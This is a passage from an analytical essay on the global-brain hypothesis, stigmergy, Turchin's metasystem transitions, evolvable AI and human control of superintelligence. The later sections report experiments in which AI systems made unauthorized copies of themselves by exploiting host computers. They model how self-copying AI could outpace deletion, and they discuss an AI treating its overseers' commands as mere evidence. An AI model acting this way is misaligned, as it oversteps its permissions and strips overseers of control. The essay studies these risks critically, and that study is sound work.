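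The groups in the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent, which suggests that the random starting links did not matter much. *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, by Bollen and Heylighen, describes a further check, in which a program browsed according to a fixed map of associations and trained 20 networks with 3,000 choices each. The networks had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.82 with the map, where 1 is a perfect match. The rules can therefore recover a known pattern fairly well, but neither paper tested whether people found information faster as a result.

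Early clicks may matter more where there is no obvious right answer. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which about 14,000 people could download unknown songs. They divided some of the participants into eight groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. A network of political opinions might develop more like these song charts than like a network of word associations, where most people connect "mind" with "thought".

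The rules also never reduce a link's strength. A link with thousands of past clicks could stay near the top long after the page it leads to was out of date, because a new and better link would have to catch up one click at a time.

Nobody has applied the three rules to the whole web. A server could record which page a visitor had just left, but not the one before it, so the transitivity rule would have required a change to the web's protocol. Heylighen later pointed to Google's PageRank as a similar mechanism. It ranks a page by the links that lead to it, directly or indirectly, turning the separate decisions of many authors into a collective recommendation.

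### Coordination through traces

Heylighen came to regard such mechanisms as examples of stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build without a plan. When a termite deposits mud, others are more likely to add mud there, and columns and arches rise. Ants leave a chemical trail on the way back from food, and other ants follow and reinforce it. The trail evaporates once the food is gone, so the colony can forget it, whereas Bollen and Heylighen's network had no way to forget.

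In his 2007 paper, Heylighen distinguished quantitative stigmergy, which makes an existing option more or less attractive, from qualitative stigmergy, which creates a new one. Ant trails and PageRank are quantitative. Wikipedia is mainly qualitative, because one person's unfinished article gives another person something to correct or extend, even if the two never communicate.

Heylighen also thought that a shared medium tends to become a "mediator" that coordinates the people or animals who use it. The first animals to cross a field flatten some grass. Others follow, a path forms, and eventually the network of paths largely determines where animals walk. People have similarly turned dirt tracks into roads with lanes and traffic lights. He expected the internet to develop the same way and to reduce conflicts among its users.

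He argued that users and their medium need different resources and so do not compete, which avoids the usual problems of free riding. This is true of a path through a field, but a website has an owner who wants the users' money and attention. Users can also exploit the medium at one another's expense. Spammers, for example, created large numbers of links to push their own pages up Google's rankings.

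Heylighen compared quantitative stigmergy to unconscious learning and qualitative stigmergy to conscious thought. He relied on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that consciousness is a "global workspace", in which specialized parts of the brain share their results. He thought the web was such a workspace for humanity. The web does let people share results, but this does not show that it supports anything like consciousness, since an office noticeboard does the same.

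### Challenge propagation

At the Global Brain Institute, Heylighen and his colleagues looked for a more general model of how problems move through a network. They called it challenge propagation. A challenge is any situation that gives an agent a reason to act, whether a problem to solve or an opportunity to use. The agent deals with what it can and passes the rest on.

Suppose a farmer posts a photograph of a diseased vine with a question in Portuguese. The numbers in a list can stand for the translation, diagnosis and treatment still needed:

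(1, 2, 1) → (0, 2, 1) → (0, 0, 1) → (0, 0, 0)

A translator takes the first step in solving the problem, a plant pathologist takes the second, and a fungicide supplier takes the third. None of them could have solved it alone, and nobody assigned their roles. If successful connections grow stronger, as in the noun experiment, the next similar question will reach the right pathologist sooner.

The model improves on ranking pages by combining the learning rules with a division of labour. But it defines a challenge so broadly that the term covers almost any message, from a medical emergency to a joke. To predict anything with the model, a researcher would have to measure what particular people can do and how they choose whom to pass a problem to.

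### Heylighen on the singularity

A technological singularity is a point at which progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it. Heylighen accepted that progress was accelerating. In 2007 he used a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, in which N is the world's population, T is the level of technology and bT is the number of people that technology can support:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

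dT/dt = cNT

The first equation makes the population grow towards the limit bT. The second makes technology improve faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on. If the population stays close to its limit, N is roughly bT, and so

dN/dt ≈ b × dT/dt = cN(bT) ≈ cN²

Under this equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so the population would become infinite after 200 years.

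The model accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, but growth then slowed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had calculated in 1960 that a similar curve would reach infinity in 2026. Heylighen suggested that the acceleration had moved from the number of people to their "human potential", which includes health, education and wealth, and cited estimates that put a singularity around 2040. Human potential is hard to quantify, as he admitted, and without a measure nobody can tell whether it follows the same curve.

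Heylighen rejected the idea that a single machine would cause the singularity. Chalmers had argued in 2010 that human-level AI would create better AI, which would create better AI still, until machines were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Heylighen replied in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the outside world through senses and actions. A closed system that improved only its own reasoning would lack that exchange. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies.

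In *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that if a body and a culture are essential, engineers can give an AI both by putting it in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers found this intriguing, but Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, so Chalmers saw no problem for an AI that had one.

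Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange. Heylighen gave good reasons to doubt that a computer isolated from the outside world could become superintelligent, but nobody needs to isolate it. Language models have further weakened his case, since they reached expert level in mathematics and programming largely by learning from text, without bodies. He could reply that the text came from millions of people, so a model trained on it is a product of distributed intelligence. That is true of how the model learned, but a single company can own and run the model.

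In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) expected an explosion of intelligence far beyond present human abilities, spread across all people and artefacts. Last (2020) calls this a "distributed singularity" in *Global Brain*. Chalmers was therefore a little misleading in counting Heylighen among the wholehearted sceptics about the singularity.

### Freedom and conformity

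Many people first worry that a global brain would reduce its members to obedient cells. Heylighen answered that scientists no longer think of organisms as centrally commanded machines, because much of their adaptability comes from parts that act with some independence. Heylighen's *Collective Thinking* (2026) adopts four conditions for collective intelligence from the journalist James Surowiecki. Members should have different views, work in parallel and judge for themselves, and the group needs a way to combine their contributions.

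Experiments support the condition about independent judgement. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

Bollen and Heylighen had considered a related objection in 1996, that links based on popularity would promote conventional opinions. They replied that authors' own links would stay in place, and that mostly specialists would visit specialized pages and strengthen specialized links. This is a fair answer for a page on an obscure branch of chemistry, but a weaker one for a page on immigration, where a large majority could push minority views far down the list.

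Heylighen's argument shows that a network needs diversity to solve problems well, but it does not establish that members have a right to refuse the network's solution. In 2007 he wrote that the internet would come to "direct, and eventually control" interactions to make them more beneficial. People may disagree about what is beneficial, and he did not say how they could overrule this mediator. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2015) proposes "distributed governance", which would spread successful social experiments, contain failures and let people replace obsolete institutions. The paper acknowledges that the mechanisms still need much more work.

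### Whether the network has goals of its own

To test whether the network has control in Joslyn's strong sense, researchers would need to find something it keeps steady despite disturbances, and show how it detects and corrects for them. They would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that keeping it steady is the goal of particular users, companies or governments. The best evidence would be that the network kept restoring the same condition, by new means, after those groups had stopped wanting it.

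Wikipedia passes the first part. If someone replaces an article with insults, editors and programs usually restore it quickly. But the editors intend this and wrote the programs to do it, so the goal is theirs. Wikipedia is also good at solving problems. In 2005, experts who checked 42 science entries for the journal *Nature* found about four errors per entry in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. So a network can be intelligent in Heylighen's sense without having any goal beyond those of its members.

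Political polarization looks like a better candidate, because many people dislike it and it persists anyway. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking of posts with a chronological feed for thousands of Facebook and Instagram users. After three months, the users spent less time on the platforms but were no less polarized. The study found no mechanism that detected a fall in polarization and corrected it, so it does not show that the network resisted a disturbance, as a believer in the global brain might say. Levi Boxell and colleagues found in 2017 that polarization in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet least, so much of its cause seems to lie outside the network.

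Social media can still contribute to political polarization. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections, and their views on political issues became less polarized, though they also knew less about the news. This suggests that the platform affected its users, but a newspaper can also affect its readers without having a goal of its own.

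The power of platform owners counts more directly against the hypothesis. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he dismissed most of its staff, restored banned accounts and changed how the site ranked posts. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. When someone does set goals for a large part of the network, it is often a company's managers, whose choices need not reflect what users want.

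### The global brain since large language models

Some supporters of the global brain welcomed language models as a new way into humanity's shared knowledge. In *Large Language Models*, a talk at Berkeley, Stock and Stock (2023) called the models "portals to the noosphere", using Teilhard's word for a planetary layer of thought. They expected the boundary between individual minds and the global mind to thin.

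Heylighen has put more emphasis on what language models lack. In March 2026 he published a post in his online newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, on why language models are not sentient and why this matters for existential risk. Two days later he published another on their lack of goal-directedness. If a chatbot needs more than fluent answers to count as having goals, the global brain does too, and Heylighen has yet to show that it meets this standard.

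In 2026 his centre in Brussels ran the Noosphere Lab with Human Energy, the organization behind the Berkeley conference. About thirty people, most of them anonymous, simultaneously edited a shared document for an hour, with no leader and no assigned tasks. In one experiment they wrote a story, and in the other a discussion paper on stigmergy. The story was harder because its parts had to fit together, and participants struggled to keep track of the plot as it changed. The paper divided naturally into sections, so people could choose the ones they knew about, but the result was repetitive and uneven.

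Heylighen concluded that stigmergy works best on tasks that people can divide, and that deleting and connecting text matter as much as adding it. He also thought anonymity made people less reluctant to change one another's work. These first impressions are plausible, but he reports no comparison with stories or papers that the participants wrote alone. Such a comparison is needed to show collective intelligence, which he defines as a group's ability to do better than its members could separately. He left copies of both documents open for slower editing, to see whether more time would improve them.

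He also asks whether people and AI systems can work together through such shared traces. The American philosopher Schneider (2024) thinks many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain network, but she associates this with surveillance, manipulation and the danger that separate AI services will combine into systems nobody controls.

Language models may also reduce the supply of traces. Stack Overflow is a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a faster answer, but the exchange is private, so other people can't correct or extend it.

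## Artificial intelligence as a proposed next transition

Several biologists and systems theorists have suggested that artificial intelligence could bring about the next major transition in evolution. Turchin gave machines a smaller role, expecting them to take over uncreative work while people stayed at the top of the hierarchy.

### Turchin on machines and creativity

In the last chapter of his 1977 book, Turchin argued that an action can be creative the first time someone does it and mechanical once others repeat it by known rules. For example, inventing a way to predict the positions of the planets was creative, but astronomers who used it had to do thousands of routine calculations. Creative success therefore produces uncreative work, which machines can do. People move up to a level that is still creative until someone finds rules for that work too, so the boundary between creative and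 uncreative work "is steadily crawling upward".

Machines in Turchin's day were already scanning photographs for the tracks of elementary particles, and he expected later machines to design experiments. Ideally, he thought, a machine would take over an activity as soon as someone discovered the system in it, but he admitted that this still took a long time.

His rule that creativity always goes outside the existing system of control implies that computers do no creative work. But suppose an AI system proved a famous conjecture with a construction no mathematician had thought of, and people only checked and simplified the proof.

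Whether such a proof would refute Turchin depends on what he meant by a system. If he meant the program and the machine that runs it, no computer could be creative, but neither could a brain that obeys the laws of physics, including Newton's. He therefore needs the other meaning, known rules and standard procedures, which his example of repeated actions also suggests. In that sense the proof would be creative, because no established procedure led to it.

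Turchin was wrong to assume that people would discover the system in an activity before giving it to a machine. Language models learned to translate and summarize texts through training, and nobody wrote down the rules they use. In the imagined case of the proof, the AI system would produce the idea and people would check it, which is nearly the reverse of the division of labor he expected.

He could reply that people would still choose the problems, and so work at a higher level, but his account doesn't rule out machines learning to choose problems too. If the boundary rises past the hardest work people can do, they will have no higher level to move to.

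### Three separate claims

People who call AI a transition may be making any of three claims. AI could be a new system of inheritance, a way to store information and pass it on. People and AI could merge into one individual that reproduces as a unit. Or AI could become a new level of control over people. Each could happen without the others. For example, writing gave people a new way to pass on information without merging them into a new individual, and a farmer controls a herd of cattle without becoming part of a larger individual.

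### AI as a new system of inheritance

In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) compared digital information with genes in five respects: storage, copying, expression, selection and variation. Cells make about one error for every 100 million to 10 billion units of DNA they copy, and computers can copy data with far fewer errors. Genes are expressed in bodies, and digital code is expressed in what programs do, such as setting prices. A video that many people download becomes more common, as a successful gene does. But digital information evolves differently from genes, which depend on random mutation, because people usually change it on purpose and can pass on improvements made during use.

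Gillings and his co-authors estimated that the world stored 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital information in 2014. The genomes of all 7.2 billion people then alive would have filled about 10¹⁹ bytes, or 1/500 as much. The DNA in all the cells on Earth would fill about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. They expected digital storage to reach that amount in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30 to 38 per cent a year. That is right for 38 per cent growth, but at 30 per cent it would take about 135 years. Neither estimate matters much for evolution, because the totals for digital storage and DNA both include copies, which take up space without adding information.

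They concluded that a major transition was already under way. It might lead to competition between biological and digital information, or to a superorganism in which the two divide the work with little conflict.

Much of the digital information of 2016 was words and pictures in a new medium. Szathmáry already counts language as an unlimited system of inheritance, so an online encyclopaedia may be only an improvement on printing. Trained AI models are a stronger candidate for the next transition because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold skills that nobody has put into words. A model with a billion 8-bit weights has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible versions, a number with about 2.4 billion digits, so its heredity is unlimited in Szathmáry's sense. Developers can copy the weights exactly, change them with more training and keep the versions that work best.

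AI therefore already has copying, variation and selection, but people do most of the selecting. In an April 2026 paper, Szathmáry, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels examined what would happen if people stopped. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems compete in an open environment and human control erodes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* quotes Szathmáry's warning that ecosystem scenarios could lead to a major transition in which AI replaces or at least dominates humans.

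The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, gives examples of both. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone designing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model modify it, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors saw this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because the agents succeed by fixing bugs and solving coding problems that people chose. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that developers are domesticating AI, and that it would become dangerous in a Darwinian way only if it "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

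Müller and his co-authors replied that animal breeders select for traits such as milk or fur, which do not make animals harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may. Boudry answered that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only move pieces, while an AI agent may be able to write code and use the internet. He has a better answer to their point that hobbyists, competitors and criminals all copy and modify openly available models. Thousands of independent breeders produced the old breeds of dog, but each still chose what to breed. Similarly, an AI system bred for fraud is dangerous but still serves the fraudster.

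The boundary is less secure if AI systems can copy themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

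For that to happen, the copies would have to multiply faster than people deleted them. Suppose each copy makes two new ones in a week and then stops, and security software deletes 60 per cent of the new ones. Each copy leaves 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 successors on average, so the population shrinks. Now suppose that one of 100 copies has a change, inherited by its descendants, that reduces the deletion rate to 40 per cent. It leaves 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 successors on average. After 30 weeks, the other 99 copies will probably have no descendants left, while the changed copy will have about 237 on average. This is why Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect control of AI to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria.

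Boudry accepts this argument and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which neither side wins permanently.

He also denies that present models deceive people in the evolutionary sense, arguing in *What Does AI Want?* that whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copying. This conflicts with his earlier point that companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining models and selecting against it. If developers keep the models that appear honest, successful deception could affect which models they copy. Human selection can therefore favour a trait that nobody wants, even if no AI system has gone feral.

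Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. The average number of lasting copies that each copy makes without human approval would be a natural first measure, because a lineage can sustain itself only if that number is at least one.

### People and AI as one individual

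Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that in a merger of humans and AI, the combined unit must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, so that natural selection can act on it as a whole. A new way to copy information is not enough. This requirement raises an old problem. If selection between groups works only on groups that already reproduce, it cannot explain how groups first came to reproduce.

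Rainey's solution is ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings make groups reproduce before they can do it themselves. He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the communities and started 60 new ones from the rest, using two samples of about 100 cells from each. The green cells grew slightly faster. When the researchers chose the surviving communities at random, green had taken over every one after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest, the mixtures lasted. The cells could not reproduce as a group, but the researchers' routine made each surviving community the parent of two new ones.

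Rainey thinks that laws or customs could do the same for people and AI. Suppose everyone has to carry an AI device, and each child receives a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices. Pairs of people and devices would differ, children's pairs would resemble their parents', and pairs that led to more children would spread. Over many generations, people and their devices might come to depend on each other so much that the rule was no longer necessary. He called some transitions of this kind "imminently realizable".

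The scheme depends on inheritance, as a standard equation from animal breeding makes clear:

R = h²S

S is the parents' average score minus the whole population's, h² is the share of this difference that the next generation inherits, and R is the resulting change. Suppose the AI in each pair gets a score for its advice on raising children. The population's average is 50, but the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, is 54, so S is 4. If every child receives an exact copy of the parents' AI, h² is 1 and the next generation's average rises to 54. If every child gets whichever model is on sale, h² is 0, so selection between pairs has no effect and any improvement in the model comes from the company that makes it.

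Present practice is much closer to the second case, because huge numbers of people use the same few models. Companies also replace their models many times in a human generation, so a parent's model would be badly out of date before a child grew up. Rainey could answer that families might instead pass on settings and stored information for use in newer models. Rainey notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that parents already hand down devices and set up new ones with their own data and subscriptions.

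Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg had made a broader case in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they saw: AI influences people's choice of partners and their access to jobs and education, people and AI shape each other, and people rely on AI for memory and decisions. People might eventually supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, quotes their description of an AI system spread across the world that does not replicate but learns from people and shapes them.

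Such a system would not yet form an individual with its users by Rainey's 2026 criteria. He distinguishes three routes. A lasting system that does not reproduce can change which people have more children, but it produces no lineage of human–AI units. AI systems that reproduce on their own could become partners of people, as the ancestors of mitochondria joined another microbe. Or AI could become part of what parents pass on to their children, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate.

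Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" if the new part comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from people. His biological precedent is transmissible cancer, such as the tumours that spread between dogs or between Tasmanian devils and have evolved as separate lineages. These cancers show that a body can give rise to a new evolving population, but they have remained parasites, and none has combined with its hosts to form a larger individual. Rainey has a closer precedent in experiments with microbes, where cells that exploited simple groups came to act as the groups' reproductive cells.

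Companies could change sooner than families, because a new branch can open within months, while a human generation takes decades. Rainey points out that businesses compete but do not normally have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all stored in portable AI systems, its owners could copy them into new companies that hired new people. Restaurant chains already do something like this with manuals, but AI might copy more of the organization. The employees would not reproduce as part of the company, however, and could leave to work elsewhere, so the union would be weaker than that between a cell and its mitochondria.

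Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, rejects extending this theory to human societies at all, because they generally do not reproduce autonomously as groups. He argues that relaxing this requirement would make the theory incoherent. Rainey's experiment is a partial answer, since selection worked on the yellow communities even though they did not reproduce autonomously. But the researchers never removed the scaffold. Rainey predicts that such communities would eventually evolve ways to keep their mixture stable. Until they do, the experiment demonstrates selection between groups, but not the emergence of a new individual.

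Dependence is even weaker evidence of a transition. Billions of people would starve without wheat and rice, and farmers control how both plants reproduce, but nobody regards a farmer and a rice field as one organism. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks agrees that a true symbiosis between people and machines would be a major transition. He adds that the growing size and complexity of AI systems is not yet evidence of such a transition, because similar changes happen in ordinary evolution.

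Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, supplements Rainey and Hochberg's proposal with the point that even a unit that reproduced as a whole might not have one mind. A beehive reproduces as a colony, but each bee has its own brain. Rainey's merger would therefore not be the union of consciousness that Turchin hoped for.

### AI as a new level of control

Turchin's definition requires a mechanism that controls many similar systems. It does not require people and AI to reproduce together, so a metasystem transition could happen much faster than a merger of the two.

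In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Last (2015) applied Turchin's idea to human history. He argued that in each transition people gained a new energy source, used a new information medium to organize it, and came under controls that reached further in less time.

| New organization | Energy | Information medium | Length of transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunting | Language | Hundreds of thousands of years or more |
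| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Farming | Writing | Thousands of years |
| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing | Centuries |
| Global society (possible) | Renewables | Internet | Unknown |

The pattern is looser than the table suggests. Last cites the Inca Empire as an example of a vast farming state, but the Incas kept records with knotted cords instead of writing. Printing spread through Europe about three centuries before coal transformed its industry, though Last adds that printing matured only in the nineteenth century. AI could join the internet in the third column, but a new medium would not be enough for a transition, because Last also expects global controls, and states still make most of the important decisions.

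AI does control people on a smaller scale. Gillings and colleagues cite, among other examples, a system that assigns work to engineers on Hong Kong's underground railway. Such a system has a goal and a representation of the jobs and staff, and it can change its instructions when something goes wrong, so it controls the engineers even in Joslyn's strong sense.

Artificial intelligence may add no new level of control. If a program replaces a human planner, the hierarchy has as many levels as before, and managers still set the goal. A navigation service that spreads thousands of drivers across different roads is a better candidate for a new level, because nobody coordinated those drivers before. But it controls only their routes, and they can ignore its advice. Turchin's definition also requires control over the "production" of the subsystems, in this case people, and neither program has that.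 Dating services come a little closer, since they influence who meets whom, but the couples decide whether to have children.

Biologists and followers of Turchin would therefore classify the same future differently. A single AI system that coordinated everyone's work and never copied itself would be a clear example of a metasystem transition, but under Rainey's criteria it would only change the conditions in which people evolve. If self-copying AI systems replaced people, they might begin a major transition in Szathmáry's sense. This would not be a metasystem transition in Turchin's sense, because no new whole would contain the people they replaced.

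*Toward aitiopoietic cognition* proposes that researchers study both kinds of transition in artificial environments, where systems might develop new levels of control and goals of their own. Companies and users set most of the goals of current AI services, so these services are instruments of control, but that could gradually change if people come to depend on them. For example, a railway can switch off its planning system only while enough of its staff still know how to plan the work themselves.

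## Who controls the highest level

If AI systems, joined minds or a mixture of the two form a new level of control above people, that level might do something people do not want. Whether people could still correct it matters more than whether it counts as a metasystem transition. Turchin's definition of control is discouraging here, because a controlled system can affect its controller only by changing what the controller perceives.

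Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* divides messages into statements, which describe something, and commands. In the usual form of control, a system C controls a system S if C receives statements from S and sends it commands. For example, if a hospital uses a program to assign nurses' shifts, a nurse who reports that she is ill sends the program a statement, and it changes the rota. A manager who tells it to allow no more than three night shifts a week sends a command. But if the program starts to treat the manager's words only as evidence of what she wants, and weighs them against its own goal, her command has become a statement and she no longer controls the program, even though she types the same words as before.

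People can therefore oversee a superintelligence only if they can still give it commands. They could remain the higher level in every respect, or they could control it in some respects while it controlled them in others. Principia Cybernetica Web calls the second arrangement "mutual control" and treats it as a combination of two one-way relations. For example, police officers control citizens, while citizens control the police through elections and courts. But a metasystem transition creates only the higher level's control over the lower one, so people would have to build control in the other direction themselves.

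Nobody seems to have published an assessment of Turchin's theory on this point. The arguments below, for and against it, come from what he and his colleagues wrote.

### Turchin's safeguards

Turchin came close to addressing this problem at the end of his 1977 book, where he asked what people would "want to want" once others could manipulate their desires. If a controller can shape people's desires, their consent no longer shows that they are well governed. To prevent humanity from being permanently trapped in a system it is content with, Turchin demanded guarantees that no control structure is "the highest one finally and irreversibly". A further metasystem transition had to remain possible above any system, however large.

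He then asked whether such guarantees were possible, but could offer only hopes. People might be safe if they understood why development needs new transitions, or if the desire to keep developing could not be removed. He thought the idea of humanity as a gigantic clock, running unchanged forever while birth and death replaced its human parts, would nauseate his contemporaries. Their descendants might not mind, so he suggested that people might have a duty to perpetuate this revulsion, though he did not know how. The suggestion also conflicts with his own warning, because fixing a desire in future generations manipulates what they want.

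His second safeguard was to keep many variants alive. He compared evolution to a walk through a labyrinth, in which people who turn right should mark the corridor on the left so that they can go back. Historians do some of this marking, but Turchin doubted that written records were enough and suggested "conscious parallelism" in solving all social problems. If three countries govern AI in different ways and one approach fails, that country's citizens can copy a working alternative instead of having to rebuild one from a description.

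These passages anticipate what philosophers and AI researchers now call lock-in, in which one group or set of values determines the future for a very long time. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died or soldiers refused to fire. AI could weaken both limits by preserving a ruler's goals exactly and enforcing them without soldiers. Turchin saw the danger of permanent control in about 1970.

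His guarantee protects further evolution, but not necessarily people. Suppose one superintelligence controls everyone, and a second then takes control of the first. The guarantee has held, because the first was not the highest level "finally and irreversibly", but people are now two levels below the top instead of one.

It is also unclear who could start the next transition. In "The Cybernetic Manifesto", on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn wrote that a metasystem transition must come from outside causes, "from 'above'". A worldwide control structure has no human society outside it. Turchin could reply that a creative person inside a system can still go beyond it, as he did himself. But a controller able to shape people's desires might prevent such a person from appearing.

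### The human user at the top

Other parts of the theory made the problem easy to miss. When Principia Cybernetica Web counts the levels of control in a computer, it explains that the hierarchy "always has the human user on the top, so we may not mention it". Turchin and Joslyn were writing about instruments, and the assumption is harmless for a program that translates Fortran, which has no goals of its own that could conflict with the user's. But the main question about a superintelligence is whether it would remain an instrument, and they assumed that it would.

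In *Epistemology*, Turchin wrote that people formalize their ideas partly to create artificial minds, which may one day "go beyond what is possible for us". If the human user is still at the top, a less capable mind will then control a more capable one. This is conceivable, since a judge can imprison someone much cleverer than herself, but she relies on police officers and prison staff to carry out her orders. Turchin did not explain what would enforce the user's orders to an artificial mind.

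Turchin and Joslyn also measured progress by new levels of control, so an AI system that took control of humanity would count as an advance. Turchin could avoid that conclusion by appealing to his own values, as he did when the sceptic questioned the word "progress". In the manifesto, he and Joslyn called the highest level of control in the universe "God", in a pantheist sense, which does not encourage readers to ask who should be able to overrule it.

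The superintelligence that Turchin expected was made of people, which seemed to settle what it would want. But a group's goals do not follow simply from its members' goals. Suppose a super-being has three members, who rank three possible projects as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Explore | Build | Rest |
| Ben | Build | Rest | Explore |
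| Cal | Rest | Explore | Build |

Two of the three prefer exploring to building, two prefer building to resting, and two prefer resting to exploring. If they first vote between exploring and building, exploring wins but then loses to resting. If they first vote between building and resting, building wins but then loses to exploring. Whoever sets the order of the votes decides what the super-being does, even though everyone in it is human and votes freely.

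### Wiener and Good

Two earlier writers had discussed the control of machines directly. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used the example of a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Wiener warned that a machine might act too quickly for people to interfere, even if they could in theory switch it off. If a machine acts once a second and its operators need ten minutes to notice a mistake, it will have acted 600 times before they respond. He concluded that people had to be sure the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. He also compared such machines to slaves. Masters want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could fully have both.

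The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better ones and set off the runaway improvement that Chalmers later described. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He presented human control as a condition that might not hold, but did not explain how to make the machine docile.

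Turchin worked in the field Wiener had founded and wrote five years after Good, yet his chapter on the future discusses machines at length without mentioning this danger. His work in programming may have made the danger harder for him to see. A supercompiler can rewrite a program, including its own, but it must preserve what the program does, so the question of a machine changing its purpose never arises.

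Turchin did see the problem of permanent control, which Good's condition leaves out. A perfectly docile machine could keep a dictator in power forever, which would satisfy Good's condition but violate Turchin's guarantee. Turchin anticipated this problem much better than the problem of controlling a machine, and people who build a superintelligence would have to solve both.

### Losing control without a new controller

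People could also lose control without anything taking it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and pass on ideas. If AI does these things more cheaply, that need disappears, and votes and purchases also lose much of their influence.

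Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from workers. If half the workers strike, it loses 40, so it has a strong reason to listen to them. Later, AI companies supply 90 of the 100 units and workers supply 10, so the same strike costs the government only 5. The constitution has not changed, and no AI system has disobeyed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

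Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a company that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that doesn't. Remedies in one area can also create problems in another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their work.

Turchin's theory would probably miss this kind of loss because governments and markets are already above individuals, so people can lose influence without any change in the number of levels. His own safeguard depends on the same need for people. In the manifesto, the super-being must preserve its members' creative free will because creativity drives evolution, but that reason would disappear if machines became more creative than people. Turchin did not have to face this possibility because he expected that people would always keep the creative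 work.

People can also become dependent on a system. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, gives an example in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. A nuclear explosion high above the United States could produce an electromagnetic pulse that destroyed most of the country's electronics. This would not have been a catastrophe in 1924, when only about half of American households had electricity, but now it would stop water supplies, transport and farms, and many people would die. When people depend on a system this much, they have little chance of correcting it by switching it off.

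Kulveit and colleagues are making a forecast. By their own figures, workers' share of American income had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the displacement they fear had not yet appeared in that measure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks reasonable for what AI can do, but less certain for how quickly institutions will hand work over to it.

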